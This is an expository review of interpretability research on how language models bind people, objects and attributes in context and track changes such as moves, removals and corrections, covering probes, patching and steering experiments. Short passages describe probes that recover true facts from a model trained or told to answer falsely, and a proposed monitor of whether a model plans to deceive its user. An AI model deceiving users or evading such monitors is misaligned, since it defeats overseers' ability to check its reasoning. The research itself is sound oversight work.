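A model that finds the key by looking up the last sentence that moved it has to match the key with the right container, and such matching is necessary even when nothing moves. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Probes may find all four names in the hidden states, but the names would be the same if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. To answer where Bob lives, the model has to link each person to the right country, which is called the binding problem. The model cannot have learned the answer in training, because the pairing exists only in this text.

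Most experiments on binding use descriptions like this one, whose facts never change. They show what a model would have to alter to update a fact, but not whether it does so, which Tang and colleagues tested separately.

### A tag shared by a person and a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model marks both halves of a fact with matching tags, which they call binding identifiers. Alice and France get the first tag, and Bob and Thailand get the second, whatever the names and countries are. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. In this account, the hidden states for the $k$-th person $e$ and the $k$-th country $a$ are

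$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ is a content vector, which depends only on the word, and $b$ is the tag.

The tags are hard to isolate, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. The estimate averages the hidden states of the second country over 500 texts with random names and countries, then subtracts the same average for the first country. The content averages out, which leaves $\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$. If the account is right, adding $\Delta_A$ to the hidden states at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand" should switch the tags without changing the content, and the model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

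This is what happened in LLaMA-30B. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text.

| Tags switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length instead | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing because making both edits restored the right answers, which would not have happened if the edits had simply damaged the hidden states.

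The tags do not seem to depend on exact token positions. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the position signals of the two people past each other, and the answers hardly changed. Combinations of tags also worked as new tags if they were far enough apart for the model to distinguish. Tags transferred between tasks as well. In texts with three people, they erased the tags and replaced them with tags estimated from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit, 0.71 from one about coloured shapes and 0.47 from one about biographies. Random vectors gave 0.31, about chance.

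Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families showed this mechanism, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a different mechanism in a question-answering task. Their interventions held the hidden states at later tokens fixed, so they show what the model retrieves when it answers, but not how it assigned the tags.

### From words to facts

A probe for whole facts would need a separate class for every combination of person and country. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) avoids this by reading the words first and then using the tags to join them. Each text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, for a total of six facts.

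The first stage uses one linear probe each for names, countries, occupations and foods. The country probe's vector for "Laos" is the average of the hidden states that carry this country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe picks the country whose vector has the largest dot product with the hidden state, or none if every product falls below a threshold.

The second stage assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the best-matching tag. For hidden states $h_s$ and $h_t$, the match is

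$$d(s,t) = h_s^\top U S^2 U^\top h_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions, out of 5,120, that matter most for binding, and $S$ holds their weights. To find these directions, the researchers moved the tags in a two-person text to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess between the two answers. They then calculated which small changes to a person and a country would *together* raise the probability of the right answer. This calculation gives a matrix of second derivatives, from which they extracted $U$ and $S$.

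The probes were trained on simple template sentences in the model Tulu-2-13b, then tested on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. The Jaccard index is the number of facts in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either.

| Text | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: Jaccard | Questions: all six facts right | Questions: Jaccard |
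|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Story | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template, model told to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Story, same instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish story, same instruction | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

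The baseline is a Jaccard index of 0.33, which is the score of a method that finds every word but pairs only half of them correctly. Such a method gets three facts right and three wrong, so three of the nine distinct facts appear in both the predicted and true lists. The probes also scored about 0.33 when the researchers replaced $U$ with random directions. The score of 0.90 on stories therefore depends heavily on binding.

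In the last four rows, the probes give far more accurate facts than the model's answers do. The instruction to answer the opposite came before the text, so in a decoder it could have altered every hidden state being probed, but the probes' scores barely changed. This is perhaps not so surprising, because a model needs the true fact to reverse it. The model trained to answer wrongly is a harder test. Its readout got worse too, with the share of completely correct texts falling from 26% to 9%.

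Feng and colleagues also tested gender bias with texts that contradicted stereotypes, such as a description of a female CEO. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but not free of bias, which suggests that stereotypes affect both the binding and the answer. With three people, the match score did not clearly separate the second from the third, so the method may be too noisy for longer descriptions.

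### What the tags encode

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the tags largely encode order of mention, which may differ from the order of events because a text can mention a later event first. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the hidden states for the boxes. In the middle layers of Llama 2, one of these directions ran from the first box mentioned to the last.

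Moving the hidden state for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about the box's contents. One step gave "stone" and two gave "map". The steps did not match this list perfectly, because the third gave "map" again instead of "coat". The next three gave "string", "watch" and "meat". The researchers explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over another.

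Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction simply encoded token position by building texts with filler words and repeated sentences, so that boxes could share a token position but differ in order. An order tag is also compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result on position, because once the model has stored "second" in a hidden state, moving that state's position signal need not change the stored order.

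Knowing that the answer is the second object is not enough to name it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the missing step in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories about what characters believe. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When a question concerns what Carla believes is in the cup, the model finds the answer in several stages:

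- In layers 20–34, the hidden states at the characters and objects contain their order numbers.
- In layers 33–38, the hidden state at "coffee" contains copies of the numbers for Carla and the cup, along with the drink's own number.
- The final token receives the numbers for Carla and the cup from the question by layer 34. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's number.
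- Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the drink's number to retrieve the word "coffee".

Each retrieval, called a lookback, works like following an address in computer memory. One copy of the address is at the final token, and another is stored next to the information it leads to.

Their best test uses a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the final token's hidden state from this story into the original run. If the hidden state contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only a reference to the first drink, the model should retrieve that drink from the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Patches in layers 34–52 gave "beer", and patches after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases.

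The model uses another lookback when a sentence states that one character can see the other. Changing that sentence's hidden states affected the answer in layers 10–23, while changing the hidden states of the question and answer affected it after layer 31. Between these ranges, only changing both affected the answer, as expected if the model was matching two copies of an address. The experiments used only two characters, which was too few to determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

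On this account, the model stores the parts with addresses and assembles Carla's belief about an object when the question arrives, instead of computing her belief about every object while it processes the story. A probe for the drink at the final token would probably fail before layer 52, even though the model already has the address it needs.

### When order is not enough

Using order of mention to find an answer works best at the start and end of a list, and a list of two or three people has almost no middle. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and designed a test that separates three ways of finding an answer.

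In a short version, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the final token's hidden state from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer depends on what that hidden state contains.

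| Content of the copied hidden state | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|
| "The second group" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |

With 20 groups, order of mention determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. The positional signal for the middle groups was spread across neighbouring groups, and the other two mechanisms supplied a more precise signal.

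The model needs the pointer because tokens in a decoder cannot attend to later tokens. For "What does Tim love?", the model can look for the token "tea", whose hidden state can carry information about Tim. The same approach fails for "Who loves tea?" because the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain anything about the tea that follows.

Copying a pointer to "pie" would have the same effect as copying the answer "pie" itself, so the researchers ran another test in which the second list's answer was "cod", a word missing from the first list. When they patched the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if they had copied a pointer, since the first list had no "cod" to point to. The model did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, where the hidden state already contained the answer.

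Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a score to one group, with a weight that also depends on that group's place. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. Predictions from order alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

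The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers inserted filler sentences, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except in the first group. They suggest this may explain why models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

### A grid of entities and relations

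So far each person has needed only one tag. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A tag for "the second person" fits both Austin and Berlin, so the model also has to encode the relation, which here is whether the city is the person's birthplace or current home.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) reports that language models use two coordinates to represent which attribute belongs to which entity and relation. One coordinate gives the entity's place in the order of introduction, and the other gives the relation's. For example, if Jose lives in Berlin, and he is the second person introduced and residence is the second relation, Berlin is at (2, 2). Each pair of coordinates defines a cell in a rough grid.

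To find the grid, the researchers took the hidden states at words such as "Berlin" from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find a few directions in the hidden states that best predict the two coordinates. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The signal was strongest in layers 10–20, and Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

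They tested whether the model uses the grid by moving a word's hidden state $h$ towards a chosen point $p$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, W^\top (p - W h)$$

Here $W$ projects a hidden state onto the grid and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The question gives one example without stating the relation (if Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?), so the model can't find "Berlin" just by matching the wording of the text. The score for "Berlin" was highest when its hidden state lay in cell (2, 2) and fell smoothly as the researchers moved the state away. Disturbing the hidden states along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while equally strong disturbances along random directions had little effect.

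An intervention could also change the question instead of the text. Shifting the relation coordinate of the example answer by one made the model favour the answer from the neighbouring relation. This suggests that the model takes the relation from the example and the entity from the question, then selects the word whose coordinates match both.

The grid persisted when the researchers removed some facts about the second and third people, or changed the order of those facts, while keeping the numbering set by the first person. A projection trained on either version predicted the coordinates in the other with an $R^2$ of around 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Across 13 arrangements of facts, some with gaps and relations that only some people had, the fit stayed at about 0.95.

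The relation coordinate is not a pure count. Jobs that a person "works as" and "serves as" had similar representations in the grid, while jobs the person hates were further away. The projection also transferred unevenly between subject areas, such as cities and occupations. Transfer improved after Dai and colleagues shifted the hidden states from one area to match the other. This is weak evidence for a common structure because they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which by itself moves the cell averages into the right places.

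The grid can also serve as a monitor. On the gender-bias test used for propositional probes, it identified the right person with 0.95 accuracy when the text fitted the stereotype and 0.94 when it did not, better than the earlier method in both cases. But all the main texts were synthetic, and the researchers did not study how the model assigns coordinates or what happens if an entity's role changes later in a text.

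### Two characters in one hidden state

In these accounts, each fact stays near its own words until the model looks it up. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether the hidden state at one token can describe several entities at once. They used 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters. Every character had one of fifteen traits, such as brave, patient or organized, and a four-sentence description that suggested the trait. One character, for example, watches raindrops run down windowpanes and collects smooth stones. They took the hidden states at each text's 32 full stops, using layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers.

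An ordinary linear probe has only one direction for "brave". If Alice is brave and Bob is patient, the probe may detect both traits at Bob's full stops, but it can't assign them to the right characters. The multi-slot probe instead has $K$ linear classifiers, called slots, which can learn different directions for the same trait. It also has a router for each character, which decides how much weight each slot gets. For character $e$ and the hidden state $h_t$, the probe computes

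$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

The router $R_e$ produces the weights $\alpha$, each slot $W_k$ scores all fifteen traits, and the weighted scores give the prediction $p$. At each full stop, the probe predicts the trait of every character described so far, for a total of 144 predictions per text. The researchers trained the routers and slots together without specifying what any slot was for, and tested them on separate texts.

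With four slots, the probe read the trait of the character being described almost perfectly, and that of the previous character accurately. It was less accurate for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait remained readable far into the text. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one.

| Overall accuracy (%) | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
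| Qwen3-32B | 29.7 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

These totals look low because most of the 144 predictions concern more distant characters. Only 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also got the previous character right would score about 46%. The results for one and two slots are close to these figures.

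The weights of the two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is brave" is almost unrelated to the one for "the previous character is brave". The similarities between traits in one slot also had a correlation of only 0.34 with those in the other. A rotation would preserve these similarities, so the second slot isn't simply a rotated copy of the first. The labels are relative, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, and the model represents the same trait with a different direction once the next description begins.

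Because the router and the slots both depend on the hidden state, this probe is more flexible than a linear one. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore also trained a separate linear probe for each combination of character and full stop. Accuracy followed a similar pattern but was lower overall, at 50.3%. The current and previous slots also appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters.

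### What the model uses the second copy for

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the copy of one character's information that is stored at the next character's tokens. They used lists of six short descriptions, such as "Alice is tall" and "Bob is cool."

| Question | Effect of changing Alice's own tokens | Effect of changing the copy at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large | Clear |
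| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No consistent effect | Clear |
| Is anyone tall? | Large | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Large | None |

For the first question, they made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. Patching Bob's and David's tokens from this list into the original shifted the answer from Bob towards David. Patching the keys, the vectors that attention uses to find relevant tokens, had a larger effect than patching the values, the information it retrieves from them. The model seems to find Bob by attending to the token where the previous character is Alice.

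For opposite traits, patching would also have copied any conflict the model had already detected, so the researchers used steering. To represent a trait $x$ of the previous character, they averaged the hidden states that follow characters with that trait:

$$v^{\text{prior}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,h_i \mid x_{i-1} = x\,]$$

The model became more likely to report a conflict when the vector for "the previous character is uncool" minus the vector for "the previous character is tall", scaled by 0.1, was added at Bob's "cool" token. The reverse edit made it less likely to report one. The edit had this effect when applied to the input of the MLP layers but not when applied to the keys and values, so the MLP layers probably compare the two characters at Bob's token.

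For the last two questions, only Alice's own tokens mattered, although a probe could read her trait from Bob's tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the model does not use the copy for direct recall. But Alice's original description was still in the context and contradicted the edited copy. The experiments show that the model relies on the original when both are available, but they don't test whether it could use the copy alone.

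### Two facts on one word

In some sentences, one word is part of two facts. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" names both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Bogdan and Lindsey tested several models on 400 prompts of this kind, requiring them to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models at the time, succeeded most consistently. Chance is 50%, but a model can reach 75% by storing one of the two facts for each object and guessing the other, so only scores above 75% show that it has stored both.

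Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at each name. The researchers attribute the original difficulty to storing two facts at one token. This is plausible, but the original sentences are also much rarer in English than either alternative, so unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the gap.

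It is unclear how the two better models do this. They may combine each person and verb into one vector, use separate slots, or store one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem by splitting the sentence in two.

### Who did what to whom

Binding also determines who acts and who is acted on. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words with the roles reversed. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference appears in the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the hidden state that Gurnee and colleagues had described in July.

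The workspace consists of directions associated with words. Each direction is the one that, on average, most directly raises the model's tendency to output its word. Researchers have proposed reading these words to monitor what a model is computing before it answers. Such a monitor would need to determine whether the model plans to deceive the user or the reverse.

The researchers varied role, word order and grammar separately, so a probe could not succeed by picking the first noun. The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified a noun's role from the hidden state at the end of the sentence. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

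| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Hidden state without the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace as small as the workspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The role is easy to read from the hidden state but not from the workspace, which does slightly worse than random directions. More flexible probes give the same ranking.

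The high scores apply only to pairs of nouns that the probe had seen in training. When the researchers trained the probe on doctors, nurses, teachers and students and tested it on drivers and passengers, it scored below chance at the end of the sentence, even with the full hidden state. They attribute this to the probing setup. At the noun, accuracy on new pairs was 0.59 to 0.64 with the full hidden state, so the evidence for a general "agent" direction is modest.

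Steering and erasure gave less consistent results. On Gemma-3-12B, pushing the hidden state along a fitted role direction made the model more or less likely to name a given noun as the agent. But it changed the difference between the two role assignments no more than pushing along the direction for somebody absent from the sentence did. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that such directions affect what the model reports about roles but not how it assigns them. However, a separate check of their editing method, swapping one noun for another, failed on all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

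Erasing the ten most active workspace directions at the noun reduced role accuracy on Gemma-3-27B-IT from 0.990 to 0.740. Accuracy on a matched recall question stayed at 0.920, and erasing random directions caused almost no damage specific to roles. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to binding. The workspace therefore contributes to role assignment in at least one model, even though a probe can hardly read the roles from it. Because that model is both large and instruction-tuned, the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

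## What pretrained models encode when the text changes an entity's state

The evidence for the tags that link Bob to Thailand comes from texts in which nobody moves. Tang and colleagues used Kim and Schuster's box task to study what pretrained models do when later sentences change the facts. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a model further trained on code, and repeated the central tests on Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that these models retrieve the relevant objects from across the text all at once, only when the question names a box, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes.

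### Three sets of probes for one text

In the paper's example, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar. Boxes 3 to 6 hold a television, a brain, a book and a pin. Then a watch goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

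All three sets of probes read the hidden state at the final "the". Each set has 100 linear probes, one for every object that can occur in the dataset.

| Probes | What each probe predicts about its object | Correct output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Which of the seven boxes it is in, if any | Box 1 for the peach, watch and apple, Box 2 for the clock, and so on; "none" for 92 objects |
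| Local | Whether it is in the box in the question | Yes for the peach, watch and apple; no for 97 objects |
| Mention | Whether the text mentions it | Yes for nine objects, including the jar |

If the model has worked out the whole world state by this point, the global probes should succeed. If it has worked out only the state of the box in the question, the local probes should succeed and the global ones fail. The mention probes test whether the hidden state contains any information about the other boxes.

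Each text leaves out most of the 100 objects, so the main score counts only those it mentions. On CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer, where chance is about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. The mention probes also did well, so the hidden state encodes which objects have been mentioned, but not where they are. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

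The local result is less impressive than the comparison with 0.5 suggests. Only three of the nine mentioned objects are in Box 1 here, and a typical box holds a smaller share, so a probe that always answers "no" would probably score above 80%. An appendix gives two better measures. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of their "yes" answers were right (precision). The box's contents are therefore clearly readable at "the", but with many errors.

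### Looking for intermediate states

The model could also spread its record across the text, updating a box's contents in each sentence that changes them. Every operation in this dataset names the object before the box, so at the last word of "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" the model has enough information to work out what Box 1 now contains. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read a box's current contents at these box numbers.

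| Where the probes read | Model | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | CodeLlama-13B | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Box number in an operation | Llama-3.1-70B | 85 | 51 | 15 |
| Box number in the question | CodeLlama-13B | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the first and last rows, so it is of little use for comparing them. Precision differs clearly, and at the operations about seven in eight "yes" answers were wrong. The researchers infer that the model combines the information about a box's contents only after the question has named the box.

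But the probes at the operations read only the last layer, because the probes at "the" had worked best near the end of the network. The last layer is a poor place to look for the contents at a token in the middle of a text, because it mostly serves to predict the next word, which after a box number is usually punctuation. The same paper gets its clearest reading of removals from around layers 5 to 10, so the probes could have missed a record of the contents in early or middle layers.

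A model might also apply the operations one by one across its layers after the question appears. Box 1 has three successive states in the example: the peach alone, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. Under this account, a probe at "the" should find the first state in earlier layers than the last. Instead, probes for the earlier states were most accurate in about the same layers as those for the final state, and less accurate overall. This would be expected if the probes for earlier states succeed only because successive states share most of their objects. The pattern held in both models and for texts with different numbers of operations. The analysis covered only texts that the model had answered correctly.

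This is evidence against a step-by-step calculation across layers, but not against every calculation with intermediate results. The permutation models combined steps in pairs, and a pair's joint effect is not an earlier state of the world, so these probes would have missed it. The researchers contrast their result with the permutation models and suspect that the two differ because the box texts name every object that moves, so a model has little need to maintain a state.

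### Adding an object

The model handles the sentence that puts the watch into Box 1 much like another line in the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced which attention heads matter for retrieving an original object and which for an added one. The two sets overlap substantially at the end, where the model looks up the object and copies its name. They overlap much less at the start, where the model ties the object to its box, though the heads that do this for one kind of sentence could largely stand in for those used for the other. In both cases, the model passes on the object's place in the order of mention, using the same directions in the hidden state. This mechanism closely resembles the lookbacks found for static texts.

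This process does not require the model to form the set "peach and watch" before someone asks for it. It also does not combine the two lookups very reliably afterwards. After a single addition, CodeLlama-13B named exactly the right objects in about 19% of texts. It usually listed either the original contents or the added objects, and rarely both.

### The "removed" tag

Removal is harder to trace because the correct answer omits the removed object. The researchers first compared the model's ranking of possible next words with and without a removal sentence. With the sentence, the removed object fell in the ranking relative to the other objects in the text. It also fell, though less far, when the question was about a box other than the one it had left.

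The researchers then looked for a signal that marks the object as removed. Another 700 probes, one for each pair of object and box, classified the pair as never there, present or removed. They read the hidden states at the object's name and at the box number in each sentence. For the jar and Box 2 in "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes were highly accurate at both words, which is unsurprising because "Remove" comes just before. But the signal doesn't accumulate. When the researchers trained probes to read the status of all pairs mentioned so far from the hidden state at the latest box number, accuracy fell to about a third, which is chance for three classes.

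To find out which of the two words the model relies on, they erased the probe's directions from one hidden state at a time. An erasure succeeded if the model then named the removed object again and still named the other contents of the box. Erasing the tag at the object's name worked in early layers, but erasing it at the box number did not work at any layer, although the probes had read it more accurately there. Erasing the tag across many layers at once or pushing the hidden state towards "present" did not help either. The results on Llama-3.1-70B were similar. A probe can therefore succeed at a place where the information has no detectable effect on the answer.

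It also suggests why removal doesn't depend on which box is named. In a decoder, the hidden state at "jar" cannot contain anything about "from Box 2", because those words come later. A tag at this position can record that a jar is being removed, but not from which box. If this explanation is right, phrasing the instruction as "From Box 2, remove the jar" might make the error less common, which would be easy to test.

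### Three predicted failures

The original benchmark could not expose the problem because each object exists only once in it. A model that deletes the jar from the whole world therefore gives the same answers as one that deletes it only from Box 2. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the two methods give different answers. The first pair of columns shows the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out. The second pair shows the share of those failures that erasing the tag fixed, at the single layer where erasing worked best.

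| Situation | Left out, 13B (%) | Left out, 70B (%) | Repaired, 13B (%) | Repaired, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the only hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

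These failures are the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers predicted them from the mechanism and then found them in the models' answers. The case of the two pills is the most convincing. The hat case is less so, because a sensible reader might conclude that the writer got the box number wrong and meant the hat in Box 3.

The peach example shows that the tag does not fully explain the models' answers. To get this right, a model has to register that the peach came back after it left, and the 70B model almost always did. Its 50% repair rate is based on only about three failures, too few to be informative. In the 13B model, erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of these cases, probably because the model also had to put the two operations in the right order. There were also signs of a suppression specific to the box, but it was too weak to override the general one.

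Tang and colleagues, who presented the work at ICML 2026, also proposed an explanation for why written reasoning helps with this task. The removal signal at the box number, the word that could tie a removal to its box, becomes harder to read as the number of consecutive operations grows, and writing out intermediate results divides the text into shorter stretches. They have not tested this explanation directly.

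### What the box probes could have missed

The global probes try to decode the whole world state from one hidden state at the end of the text. A transformer does not need to store it there, because attention can reach every earlier token. The binding experiments found that facts tend to stay near the words that introduced them. If the model keeps each box's contents at that box's latest mention, it has a record of the world state that the global probes would miss. With accuracy below 0.3, these probes must also have missed many objects that never moved, so their failure is as much evidence about where the model keeps the layout as about whether it updates it.

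A linear probe could also have missed a nonlinear code, as linear probes missed the colours of Othello discs until researchers changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "current player's" and "opponent's". It could also have missed a linear code with a shifting reference point, such as "the box in the current sentence".

The prompts are also a problem, because Tang and colleagues gave the models only the bare text, without instructions or examples. When one operation affected the box, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of non-empty boxes in 12.6% of texts, and Llama-3.1-70B got 28.8% right with empty boxes included. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy to 91.3%. The examples also changed some details of how CodeLlama handles removal, so they may change the method itself. The tests for incremental tracking have not covered the conditions under which Llama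 does the task well.

Even so, the behaviour is hard to reconcile with the model keeping an accurate record of each box. If it did, removing a pill from Box 0 should not make it stop reporting the pill in Box 3. For these models and prompts, the better explanation is that the model looks up a box's contents when asked about them. The failures support this more strongly than the probes do.

### Swaps and corrections

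Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on probes. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. A sentence then swaps the contents of R and S, and a question asks what is in R. Either the model updates its representation of what each box contains after the swap, or it keeps the original representation and looks up S instead of R when it answers.

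They copied hidden states between pairs of texts in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Information about the sock passed directly from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence first. In the most direct test, they patched the hidden state at the full stop after the swap, before the question. If the model had stored a new layout there, the patch should have changed its answers about all three boxes. It had only a limited effect, on the box in question. A patch at the colon just before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect on every box.

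So the model encodes the swap before the question and applies it afterwards. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Copying one group of heads' attention pattern from another text made the model favour whichever object in the current text was at the place it would have attended to in the other text. These heads therefore seem to carry a location rather than the object itself. However, the texts contained only three boxes and usually one swap, and redirecting the question would get harder after many swaps.

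A withdrawn fact can affect a model's answer even when the answer cannot attend to the original words. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used short texts that give a meeting's day as Thursday and then correct it to Monday. In eight of nine models, the probability of Thursday relative to Monday was roughly 2 to 10 times higher than in texts where Thursday was the day of a dinner. In six of the models, the effect remained when the researchers blocked only the answer from attending to the withdrawn sentence. It disappeared when they blocked all later tokens from doing so. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through later tokens, including the correction itself.

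Hidden states after a change can thus still carry information about what was true before it. An incremental tracker would need to carry earlier information forward, but here the information carried forward is outdated and should have been dropped.

### Old and new values in conversation

Dialogue is a more natural test than tasks with numbered boxes, because people change their minds about restaurants and trains in ordinary conversation. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) probed eight models on two collections of conversations with booking assistants. They compared probe results at the words where a user states a preference with results at the last token before the model writes its database query.

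At that last token, linear probes could identify fairly well which kinds of preference were in force, such as an area or a price range, but were much worse at identifying the values. Three turns after the user had stated a value, probes identified it with 96–99% accuracy at the original words and 18–31% at the last token. When the researchers supplied the name of the preference, so that the model only had to fill in the value, accuracy rose to 62–94%. This closely resembles the box result. The model keeps general information available and retrieves a specific detail once the text makes clear which one is needed.

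After a user changed a preference, probes could still read the old value at its own words and the new value at its own. The old value had to remain readable, because later text cannot change a decoder's hidden states at earlier words. The more useful test was whether a probe at the last token could pick the valid value from the pair. On matched dialogues, it was right 51–59% of the time, where chance is 50%, and more flexible probes did no better. Yet on the items the probe got wrong, three of the larger models still chose correctly 76–82% of the time. A failed probe therefore did not mean that the model was unable to tell which value was current, and the low global scores on the box task may not show ignorance either.

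A value's original mention also continues to influence the model after the user replaces the value, though less strongly. When Dokme and Heck hid the original mention, support for the value fell by an average of 14.7 log-probability units if the value was still valid and 6.3 if the user had since replaced it.

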